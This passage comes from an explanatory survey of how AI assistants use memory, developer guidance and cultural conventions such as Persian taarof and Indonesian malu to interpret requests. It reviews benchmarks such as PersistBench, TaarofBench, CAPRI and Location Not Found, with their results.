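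These rates don't measure how often ordinary users have the problem, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. They also gave each model three tries at the samples in the last two columns and counted a single bad reply as a failure, while for helpful memories they used one try. When they swapped memories between samples at random, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original. Most failures therefore come from memories with some misleading connection to the request, such as a shared phrase or a broad common theme. In one frequent pattern, the model applied the user's characteristics to somebody else. For example, a vegetarian who asked what her brother should order at a steakhouse might get a list of salads.

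Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering did consistently better. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later models may behave differently.

### What more context costs

A model given all of a user's records may still fail to pick out what matters. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *According to Me*, collected about four years of personal images, videos and emails and tested memory systems on questions that depended on them. Some questions contained personal references to resolve, and some involved conflicting evidence. On the hardest set, the systems answered fewer than 20 per cent of the questions correctly. Storing items from different sources in one fixed structure worked better than storing free-form descriptions.

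Extra material can also pull an answer away from the request. *PersistBench* is about memories that are already in the prompt, but *OP-Bench* (2026) traces part of the problem to retrieval. The systems it tested retrieved memories even when none was relevant, and the models then gave them too much attention. A stricter similarity threshold filters out unrelated memories, but it also excludes helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the cosine threshold from 0 to 0.6, failures from unrelated memories fell from 50 per cent to 0, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 20 to 97 per cent. One likely reason is that a memory can be important to a request without having much similarity to it, as with "User is vegetarian" and "Plan a birthday dinner for six".

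Letting another model choose the memories had a milder trade-off. Failures from unrelated memories fell from 50 to 31 per cent, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 19 to 27 per cent. Deference to stored beliefs hardly changed. The researchers also tried telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary, which made the models safer but less useful. An automated search produced a more balanced prompt, with instructions to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and not to treat the user's opinions as facts. Pulipaka and colleagues think the most effective approach is to prevent unsuitable memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately.

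People may also disagree about what counts as unsuitable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a scoring model on users' judgements of replies that drew on memory in different ways, instead of assuming a fixed rule for when personal details are welcome.

Stored facts also go out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tests four language models and six memory systems on constructed conversations that run for weeks or months while the user's circumstances change, and penalizes answers that rely on outdated information. The models and memory systems often reused facts that were no longer true, and the memory systems brought only marginal improvement. Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that she lives in Leeds and in May that she has moved to Bristol. If the assistant stores both facts without dates, it may respond to "Find me a dentist" in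 June by suggesting one in Leeds. The designer can date every memory, let a new fact replace the one it contradicts, and delete short-lived facts after a while. But the user may still ask for "a photo of the old flat", which the assistant needs the old address to interpret. Keeping that address with an end date takes almost no extra work and covers both requests.

Privacy is harder to trade off, because the user is the one who loses it and she may not know that she has. Personal details in a prompt can also spread further than she expects. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives her income and social security number to find out whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a page that promises an instant check if it puts both into a web address. Opening that address could expose them to whoever runs the page, so OpenAI wants the assistant to look for a legitimate source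 instead. Designers can have a system ask for a location only when a request needs one, keep health and financial details out of long-term memory unless the user asks to save them, and show her a list of memories that she can delete. Once she has read the list, she also knows what the system has stored about her, so those facts can become common ground.

### What developers tell their models

Once the context is in the prompt, the model still has to decide how much to read into the request. Companies that train models have begun to publish rules for this, including OpenAI's Model Spec and *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Both documents state intentions, and both companies admit that their models don't always act as intended. The OpenAI rules described here come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised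 the document in August 2026, changing what it says about teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, and making smaller edits.

Anthropic distinguishes between a user's immediate desire, which is the outcome she asks for, her final goal, which is the reason she wants it, and her "background desiderata", which are standards she might not mention even if asked. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably also wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. She probably also wants the code kept in the same programming language. OpenAI asks for much the same with less structure. Its models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider "plausible implicit goals and preferences", including those of developers and third parties.

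Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. OpenAI mostly warns about actions an assistant might take. An assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task. A user who describes a quarrel with a colleague may welcome advice, but the assistant must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

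When a request remains unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. The model should generally assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. But average people in Chicago and Delhi write dates differently, and the rule doesn't specify whose format to assume. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine.

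The two companies differ more on what a product's purpose rules out. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up an assistant to give recipes and cooking advice, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The instructions don't mention sport, but OpenAI considers the request contrary to their spirit and wants the model to steer the user back to cooking. In Anthropic's example, a user asks a software product's customer service assistant a general coding question. Claude can typically help, because the operator (Anthropic's word for a business that builds on Claude) would probably want it to. Coding is closer to software support than sport is to recipes, so the examples don't directly conflict. Still, Anthropic's general rule is that Claude should help with requests the operator neither covers nor excludes, within the spirit of the instructions, while in OpenAI's example a narrow purpose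 limits what the model should help with.

An operator's purpose can also explain an instruction that looks odd by itself. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays, and Claude should give the operator similar benefit of the doubt. The setting can also affect how much Claude trusts what a user says. When someone who claims to be a nurse asks about overdoses, Claude should be more willing to answer if the operator says Claude is working with intensive care teams, and more hesitant if Claude is running as a coding assistant.

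### Formal English and a user who writes in French

Anthropic also discusses a case in which an operator writes "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and a user then writes in French. The operator may have been thinking about tone and assumed users would write in English, or may want replies in English whatever language the user chooses.

The wording gives some support to each reading. An operator that cared only about tone could have written "respond formally", so "only" and "English" favour the second reading. But the rest of the instruction is about tone, as one might expect from an operator who never pictured a French speaker. Comparing the wording with alternatives, which worked for "some" and "all", helps much less if the operator never considered other languages.

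The rest of the system prompt may show whether the operator cared about tone or needed English. If it describes a hotel that welcomes guests from all over Europe, the operator would probably be happy with formal French. If it says that English-speaking supervisors review every conversation, Claude should reply in English. If the prompt doesn't help, Anthropic suggests that Claude might answer formally in both languages. The English half is unnecessary if the operator cared about tone. If the operator needed English, supervisors can read that half, though the French half violates the instruction to use only English.

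Answering twice works here because one reply can cover both readings, but an assistant that books a table for both 3 April and 4 March makes at least one unwanted booking. The operator can prevent the ambiguity more easily than the model can, since it knows why it wrote the instruction. It could replace the original with a shorter instruction, such as "Use a formal tone, in whatever language the customer writes" or "Reply in formal English, because our reviewers read only English".

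## Teaching a model how a culture uses words

A model that answers a French user in formal French may still misinterpret what she means. Speakers of a language share conventions about when an offer is serious, how to refuse politely and what can be left unsaid. A model can write the language almost perfectly but have learned few of these conventions, or it can have learned them but not apply them.

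### Why fluency comes without the conventions

A model can learn Indonesian grammar from any Indonesian sentence, but only a few sentences contain examples of how Indonesians turn down an invitation. Most models are also trained on little text in languages other than English. In a 2026 article in The Jakarta Post, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin notes that English made up about 89.7 per cent of the training text for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and that other languages made up only about 5 per cent of the training text for Llama 3. Arabic accounts for less than 1 per cent of large training datasets.

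Text by native speakers isn't always about their culture. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched Aya, a large collection of questions and answers that native speakers wrote in 65 languages, and judged only 457 of its 14,210 Arabic items to be about culture. The general questions they discarded included how many hearts an octopus has.

Guo and colleagues suggest that locals often leave everyday customs unspoken, and that these customs get more discussion in foreign languages, where somebody has to explain them. Steffensen's Indian reader, for example, took an arranged marriage so much for granted that she didn't mention it. To find such customs, Guo and colleagues asked students living abroad to search social media for phrases like "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad".

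Developers often fill gaps by translating English material, which carries English-speaking habits with it. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, had this problem when they adapted existing tests into Slovene. In one English item, a mother says that her son's new girlfriend "is 100% polyester", meaning that her behaviour isn't natural. The translators replaced this with a Slovene phrase about playing blind mice, the local name for blind man's buff. They also had to replace a joke about a French mime who "went quietly" with a new story about two clowns sacked from a circus. Other items had been translated into English from Korean, and the translators sometimes had to check versions in further languages to work out what they meant. Training material has the same problem. Two of the preference datasets that Guo and colleagues compared with their own were translated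 from English.

Ratings can make a model worse at learning how a culture uses words, because raters judge politeness by their own habits. If most of them would say "thank you" when a host offers coffee, the model learns to accept at once, even where a guest should first say no. Guo and colleagues found only a few public multilingual preference datasets that were neither translated from English nor rated by AI models.

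### Advice in perfect Indonesian

Barkin's interest began with a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. The reply was fluent and had the right tone, but its advice was to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, thinks this advice reflects American assumptions. He says Indonesian families tend to care more about consensus and harmony.

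He then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. One of his test words was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, like the feeling someone has after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition. When a question used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant, all three treated it as a private feeling, and one representative answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence. The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, warns that such advice could alienate users from their own communities.

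This is one scholar's finding, and his article gives examples rather than counts. It also doesn't compare the models' answers with advice from a range of Indonesians, some of whom would presumably also recommend speaking directly. The result for *malu* is better evidence than the family dispute, because the same models described the word's meaning correctly and then failed to use it.

### Does the model follow the language or the country?

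Barkin cites an Oxford study which found that models do most of their reasoning in English and translate at the end. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a related pattern inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They asked it the same 50 questions about everyday culture in each of seven countries, such as who the country's most famous footballer is, using that country's language. For every question, they traced the path that led to the model's answer, which is a network of internal features where each connection is weighted by how much it contributed.

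They compared paths with a measure called weighted Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of connection i in the two paths. The score ranges from 0 for paths with nothing in common to 1 for identical paths. Because the weights in each path add up to 1, two paths that share half their weight score 0.33.

The overlap was 0.56 between English questions about the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.19 between English questions about the United States and China. It was only 0.02 between English and Chinese questions about China. Cho and colleagues conclude that the language of a question affects the path more than the culture the question is about. In an exception they couldn't explain, questions about South and North Korea overlapped much less in Korean (0.10 or below) than in English (about 0.45), although the two countries share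 a language.

The comparison is slightly biased toward language over culture. Changing "the UK" to "China" alters one part of a sentence, while translating the sentence alters every word, so some of the difference must come from the wording itself. The near-zero overlaps also don't rule out a small English core of the kind the Oxford study describes, since it might add little to the score. But the finding suggests a practical risk that a model could learn a custom from Persian text and fail to use it when asked in English.

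### "Be my guest"

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness. People make offers that they may not intend, refuse things that they want, and play down compliments. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, use a taxi ride in Iran to show how it works:

1. At the end of the ride, the driver says "Be my guest this time."
2. Taken literally, this means that the ride is free. A visitor might thank him and get out.
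3. An Iranian passenger knows that drivers who expect the full fare say this too, so she doesn't treat it as a real offer.
4. She insists on paying. The driver may repeat his offer, and she insists again.
5. The driver takes the money, and both have been polite.

The two passengers differ in the likelihood, the part of the interpretation formula that gives the probability of the words under each meaning. Suppose one driver in 100 really wants to give the ride away and always says "be my guest". If half of the other drivers also say it out of politeness, the probability that the ride is free is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.495), or about 2 per cent. The visitor comes from a place where perhaps one in 1,000 drivers who expect payment would say it, so he calculates 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099), or 91 per cent. Both passengers reason correctly, but they disagree because they have learned different conventions.

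The ritual also depends on communal common ground, since the driver can safely make the offer only if he expects his passenger to refuse it. Some Persian speakers reject the ritual openly when they want a frank answer.

### How TaarofBench works

Gohari Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench to test whether models know these conventions well enough to use them. They identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references and wrote scenarios based on them. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scenario with different places or people, for a total of 450. (The paper gives the number of originals as 100 in one place and 150 in another, but only 150 fits the total.) Five native speakers reviewed all the scenarios.

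Each scenario specifies a place, roles for the user and the model, some background, the user's opening words and the expected kind of response. The model receives everything except the expected response and has to reply in character. In one scenario, a boss in an Iranian office gets up to pour himself coffee and asks an employee whether he wants some. The employee should decline at first. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof. In the others it would be out of place. For example, an employee brings a traditional tea from her culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who would seem disrespectful if he refused.

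GPT-4 also scored the replies. It read the scenario, the reply and the expected response, then gave a yes or no for whether the reply met the expectation. Its scores matched human judgements on 94 per cent of the 50 replies that the researchers checked by hand.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers (who grew up around the language without being fully immersed in it), and 11 had no Iranian background.

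| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| People without an Iranian background | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where taarof was expected, the models did about as well as people without an Iranian background, or worse. They scored high where it was out of place, but a model that took every offer at face value would also do well there, so those scores don't show that the models recognised such situations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have improved.

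Gohari Sadr told IBM Think, IBM's online magazine, that models could define taarof and list ten examples of it, yet often fell back on Western politeness in the role-play. As with *malu*, a quiz of cultural facts would not have revealed the problem, and neither did a general measure of politeness. Intel's Polite Guard program rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent of them met Persian expectations.

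Some participants without an Iranian background avoided the expected reply because it felt rude or insincere to them. In one scenario, a host whose guest has already declined chocolate several times says "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should accept out of respect, but one participant answered "Excuse me? I said no!" It matters who rates a model's answers, because raters like these would probably train it away from taarof.

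### Persian prompts and wrong reasons

All five models did better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. On the scenarios that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The larger models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers showed, which fits Cho and colleagues' finding that a question's language strongly affects how a model processes it.

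Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios hardly changed the results for the three larger models, but Llama's accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. Although scored as a loss, the drop is arguably right, because nobody should assume taarof in an office that could be anywhere. The larger models' answers seem not to have depended on the country. This is a problem for the people most likely to need help, such as tourists, who will usually ask in English what an Iranian host means.

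Some replies met the expectation for the wrong reason. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, with the explanation that men and women in Iran shouldn't share food. Declining was correct, but the same norm of declining applies between two men, so the explanation would mislead anyone who relied on it. In 110 matched pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o scored 43.6 per cent when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man.

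TaarofBench also differs slightly from most assistants' work because the model plays an Iranian employee or guest, whereas an assistant more often has to interpret what somebody else has written. Only about a quarter of the scenarios test whether the model recognises a ritual phrase and responds to it. In another scenario, a boss invites an employee who is allergic to seafood to a sushi dinner, and the employee is expected not to mention the allergy at first. An assistant organising the dinner needs to know this convention so that it doesn't take a cheerful "yes" to mean the employee can eat everything, but it doesn't need to hide its own user's allergies.

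### Training a model in taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried three methods of teaching taarof to Llama 3 8B. They kept 105 scenarios for testing and built 532 training examples from the other 345. The examples used replies from the five models, plus good and bad replies that GPT-4 wrote and people checked.

The simplest was to put 12 solved examples in the prompt, one for each kind of situation. This doesn't change the model. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to produce a good reply to each scenario. The third was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, one good and one bad. It adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

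loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(g) / π₀(g)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b)) ] )

Here π(g) and π(b) are the probabilities that the model gives to the good and bad replies, and π₀ gives the same probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. In the taxi example, the good reply insists on paying and the bad one accepts the free ride. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The model learns both what to say and what to avoid, because the loss falls when insisting becomes more likely and when accepting becomes less likely. If training doubles the probability of insisting and halves that of accepting, the loss falls to 0.22 with β set to 1.

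| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

DPO brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8 per cent, though the speakers answered a different selection of scenarios. Supervised fine-tuning mostly helped with scenarios the model had been trained on. On those that called for taarof, it scored 93.5 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent on new ones. With twelve examples in the prompt and no training, the model did almost as well on new scenarios as it did after supervised fine-tuning.

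The new scenarios probably relied on types of taarof that also appeared in training, so the test was fairly easy and the result is little evidence of how the model would handle customs it had never practised. The right-hand column appears to rest on only 27 scenarios, so the rise from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent amounts to two more correct replies. Every scenario also takes place in Iran, and nobody tested whether the trained model would now apply taarof elsewhere, for example by politely refusing coffee in Chicago.

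GPT-4 checked only whether a reply met the stated expectation, so some strange replies passed. In a cinema scenario, the trained model correctly insists on buying the popcorn, but explains that its friend is "a guest in our home". In other cases training didn't help. When an elderly man on his porch offers a child some strawberries, the model with supervised fine-tuning still accepts immediately.

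### Implied meaning in Slovene and four Indian languages

Brglez and Vintar tested a wider range of implied meanings with 405 multiple-choice questions in Slovene. The larger of their two tests has 300 questions about remarks that may break one of Grice's maxims. Fifty-seven volunteers answered 50 questions each, so every question had at least six human answers. The table shows average scores on the 240 questions that the researchers used to test models.

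| | Slovene instructions | English instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | not tested |
| GPT-5-chat | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 74% |
| GaMS 27B, trained further on Slovene | 65% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 43% | 51% |

GPT-5 nearly matched people, but it did less well on questions where a speaker said too little or too much for the purpose. With Slovene instructions, it got 66 per cent of these right, while people got more than 80 per cent. On the smaller test of irony, metaphor and humour, GPT-5 scored 99 per cent. Brglez and Vintar warn that the models may have seen the original English questions in training, and that many items are still close enough to the English that a model can rely on what it learned in that language. The scores may therefore overstate how well GPT-5 understands remarks that Slovenes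 make to one another.

In *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), four native speakers, one per language, wrote 578 items from scratch instead of translating them. The items are in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, typed in the Latin letters that many people use for these languages. In one Hindi item, a customer in a clothes shop asks for "beech wala", the middle one, and means the suit with the middle price. Several models chose the suit mentioned second in the conversation.

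Gemma 4 31B did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 86 per cent correct. In another task, the models had no interpretations to choose from and had to decide whether a remark supported a conclusion, contradicted it or left it open. Gemma got only 43 per cent right, and Command A, a larger model from Cohere, got 46 per cent.

The models' mistakes were often literal readings. When they got a multiple-choice question wrong and one of the options was clearly the literal reading, they chose that option 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. For example, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try"), which Hindi speakers recognise as a polite refusal. The models predicted that she would come, so an assistant counting dinner guests would wrongly include her.

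On a quarter of the items in the second task, all the models compared failed. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared weakness. Some of these items may also have debatable answers, since one speaker wrote each item, although the whole team reviewed them.

### What each method needs and what it can break

Adding local text to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, needs the most data and has to happen early. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B suggests what it can achieve. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen scored 7.3 out of 10 on questions about Chinese culture before any cultural training, while Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 6.5. On Japanese culture, Qwen scored 3.8 and Gemma 5.1. Qwen presumably learned more from Chinese text, and that advantage didn't carry over to Japan. Barkin likewise reports that when colleagues disagree at work, Chinese models tend to advise silence or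 indirect phrasing, while Western models recommend correcting the colleague directly in private.

Most regional models start from another developer's model and add local text, which costs less than training one from scratch. Barkin doubts that this changes much, because he says SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, for the Indian language Kannada, keep the core logic of the American models they are built on. The test scores are consistent with his doubts. Dorna, which was built from Llama 3, did no better than Llama 3 on taarof in English or Persian. GaMS scored ten points below Gemma 3 on the larger Slovene test, and on jokes it scored 42 per cent to Gemma's 78. Sarvam 105B, which had dedicated training in Indian languages, scored 77 per cent on the Indic multiple-choice questions, nine points below Gemma 4.

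Only Dorna gives a clean comparison, though. GaMS builds on Gemma 2, an older model than the one that beat it, and its developers say it needs more training. Sarvam equalled or beat Gemma 4 in every category of the Hindi multiple-choice questions but fell behind in the other three languages. A fairer test would compare each regional model with the model it started from. Until someone does that, a developer shouldn't assume that more text in a language will teach its conventions.

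Preference training needs far less material, but community members have to judge it. Guo and colleagues asked nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) to rate replies from nine models to 3,490 questions. They then used DPO to train four models on the best and worst reply to each training question. The average score rose for all four models in all three languages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 on Chinese culture, and Gemma 2 9B's from 5.3 to 5.8 on Arab culture. Their data also worked better than general preference sets that were 3 to 17 times as large.

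Nine of the 60 scores for separate categories, such as social norms or proverbs and slang, fell. Five of those were in Mistral 7B, the weakest model to begin with. With so few raters, a model may also learn the raters' personal tastes along with the culture. Second raters agreed closely with the first on a sample of questions, which makes this less likely, but they could all have come from similar backgrounds. Larger collections are appearing, such as the 2025 training set described in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models*, which combines 11,865 preference examples from CARE with 15,459 of its own.

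Retrieval adds cultural information to the prompt when a request seems to need it, without changing the model. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) considers two sources, a purpose-built database and a web search. A database lets its makers check each entry, and a search finds newer material. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) applies retrieval to the culture of the Hakka, a Chinese minority community, partly because developers can update such a database without retraining the model.

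But the system may retrieve the wrong custom. For example, a search for "be my guest" could find advice for hotel staff. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) warns the model that retrieved statements "may describe a different country, group, or situation", and tells it to keep any limits on where they apply. Retrieval also can't do much if the model already knows a custom but fails to use it. The 12 solved examples that raised Llama's score by 20 points suggest that retrieving examples of people using the custom, instead of a definition, could help.

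To teach a model one well-documented practice, a developer could start with examples in the prompt, then collect preference pairs if the examples don't help enough. For a product that serves many countries, retrieval is easier to extend and correct, as long as the system can tell which country's customs apply.

### Whether written rules freeze a living practice

All these methods except pretraining require somebody to say what the right response is, and taarof doesn't have exact rules. "Spell it out as an explicit rule, and it stops being taarof," Ali Emami, one of TaarofBench's creators, told IBM Think. Gohari Sadr says some cases vary with region, generation and personality. Telling wedding guests to bring as many people as they want is common in smaller Iranian cities but unusual in Tehran. Her team kept only forms of taarof that were broadly agreed on, but the native speakers still didn't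 give the expected response almost a fifth of the time.

A model trained on a single correct answer could therefore apply traditional manners more strictly than many Iranians do. It would treat a young Tehran woman's first two refusals of coffee as politeness, and might offer it a third time even if she had meant them.

Avoiding written rules doesn't solve this, because a model that learns only from old text also preserves its writers' habits, with no record of who they were. It's better to write the custom down with its limits. An entry could record that the wedding phrase is common in small cities, along with the year, the number of people consulted, and how many of them would take it literally. A system can use the entry as evidence and revise its interpretation when the user's own words suggest a different meaning. Somebody has to keep collecting those judgements, and Lauren McHugh Olende,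 who works on open AI at IBM, calls the work "complex, slow and expensive".

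## Inferring a user's background and acting on it

A system that has learned the conventions of India, Iran and Britain still has to work out which apply to a given user. Suppose a user mentions an order from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, and later writes "My rent is going up by 2,000 a month, should I move?" The increase would be modest in rupees but could be ruinous in dollars.

To interpret "2,000" correctly, the system has to recognise the shop name, Flipkart, as a cultural cue, a detail that is evidence of the user's community. It also has to have learned that people in India normally pay rent in rupees, and to apply that information to the number. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work. Each failure can lead to the same advice that assumes dollars, but each needs a different fix. If a system already recognises Flipkart and has learned about rupees but doesn't apply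 that information, more text about India will help little.

### A test that separates noticing from using

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) presents CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 short English conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each ends with a question about one of 172 images, such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The model must choose between answers like 104 °F and 40 °C. The researchers used images because a written description of the scene might have hinted at one unit or the other.

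Most of the questions are about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and each country has a standard unit for these. The others ask for a word to describe the time on a clock or a quantity, such as the number of eggs in a basket. These have no single correct answer. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US.

The researchers started from conversation templates with two gaps and filled the gaps with details from each country. In one customer-support chat, the user gives a name and a phone number. He is James on (302) 555-0182 in the American version, and Antoine on 06 12 34 56 78 in the French one. Every conversation then comes at six cue levels:

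1. The final question alone.
2. The whole conversation, with neutral details in place of the cues.
3. The conversation up to the first cue, followed by the question.
4. The conversation up to the second cue, followed by the question.
5. The whole conversation with both cues.
6. The neutral conversation with a statement such as "I am from France".

The models did two separate tasks. In one, they named the user's country, which shows whether they detected the cues. In the other, they answered the question, which takes all three steps.

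To check that the cues worked, the researchers asked people who had lived in each country for at least five of the past 15 years to play the chatbot. These participants chose the right unit 91 per cent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because it excludes people who misunderstood the task or got most of their answers wrong.

### Averaging over likely backgrounds

Miao and colleagues also describe what an ideal system would do. It wouldn't pick one country and then answer as if it were certain. It would consider every background the user might have and weight each by its probability:

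P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, B) × P(B | conversation)

B is a possible background, and Σ means adding up the results for every B. The last term is how likely the background is, given the conversation so far. The term before it is how likely the answer would be if the user had that background.

Suppose the cues are vague, and the system gives France, Brazil and India a probability of 0.3 each and the United States 0.1. The first three countries all use Celsius, so the system can choose Celsius with a 0.9 probability of being right, even though it has little idea where the user is from. If the user asks about a price instead, the same evidence doesn't help the system choose among euros, reais and rupees, which are tied at 0.3 each.

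The researchers use this sum as a standard for judging the models in the study, none of which calculates it. They adapted it from the Rational Speech Act model's idea of a speaker who chooses words to suit the listener.

### Models notice more than they use

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they gave the right unit in roughly 30 to 60 per cent of cases because they could guess a plausible one from the image. With one cue, they named the right country around 80 per cent of the time, but their choice of units improved far less. With two cues, they almost always named the right country but still often gave the wrong unit.

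Stating the country narrowed the gap for every family of models except Llama. Llama 3.2 11B seemed unable to connect a country with its units, so its main problem was probably not knowing the conventions. The other models evidently knew them, since stating the country helped them so much.

The prompt for the question already told the models to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", but it didn't tell them to infer that background first. When the researchers added that instruction, the larger models chose units about as accurately as they guessed the country. Letting a model reason without the instruction also helped, but less. With either method, smaller models were still clearly less accurate at choosing units than at guessing the country.

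The written reasoning shows a similar difference. After the instruction, the smallest Gemma 4 model explicitly connected the user's background to its answer in 3 per cent of cases, and the largest did so in 93 per cent. The researchers counted these connections by searching for words such as "so" and "since", so they missed some that the models left implicit.

This resembles taarof, which models could define but often failed to practise. It is fairly good news for developers, because adding a sentence to a prompt costs much less than retraining. But every measurement question in CAPRI has a correct local unit, so a model can't lose marks for adapting too much. The study doesn't show whether a model that first infers everyone's background would also use it where the user doesn't want it to. It also tested small or inexpensive models to limit costs, and the leading assistants may do better.

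### What models assume without any cues

Given only the final question, the models mostly declined to name a country. When they did name one, it was most often the United States. Qwen3-VL 32B, a Chinese model, named the United States 94 per cent of the time, while the 8B version declined.

Yet the models mostly chose metric units, which isn't what Americans use. Prices were the exception, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite giving every price in dollars and the other models doing much the same. The models' defaults therefore don't seem to be based on one imagined user, and a developer can't predict how a model will interpret a price by default from how it interprets a temperature.

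The amount of text about each unit explains only part of this. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" about twice as often as all the other currencies in their test combined. But they found metric and imperial terms for room size about equally often, and imperial terms for speed more often than metric ones.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious version of the problem, where the answer depends on a place that nobody has mentioned. They translated 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", into 12 languages, collected 2,156 answers for 49 places, and then put the questions to 32 models.

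In languages other than English, models gave the American answer in 50 per cent of replies, compared with the 26 per cent expected if they had no preference for the United States. The expected figure is that high because countries often share an answer. In the data, for instance, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. The difference averaged 24 points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

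The 50 per cent isn't an error rate, because it includes several kinds of reply:

| What the model did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the local answer and added the American one | 17.5% | A question in Korean about "my" international phone code gets +82 and also +1 |
| Chose an answer that fits the US and only some of the places that use the language | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets 911, which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain |
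| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | A question in French about when the constitution was signed gets 17 September 1787 |

Listing several answers can help when a question is ambiguous, and an extra phone code is only a small nuisance, but answering from the wrong constitution is clearly a mistake. Models trained to follow instructions gave the American answer more often than the same models before that training, mainly because they listed more answers and often included the American one.

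The models also favoured some countries over others with the same language. Replies in Spanish gave too much weight to Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and too little to Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Replies in French gave too little to Haiti, Congo and Mali. Population explained much of this, though a country's weight grew much more slowly than its population.

Mor-Lan and colleagues treat this as unfair to smaller countries. As a single guess it is defensible, since a random Spanish speaker is much more likely to be Mexican than Honduran. But Hondurans will then get the wrong answer repeatedly, and a fluent reply in their own language gives them no reason to suspect it. According to *SituatedQA* (2021), question-answering models of the time had a similar bias, leaning heavily towards assuming that the person asking was in the United States or India.

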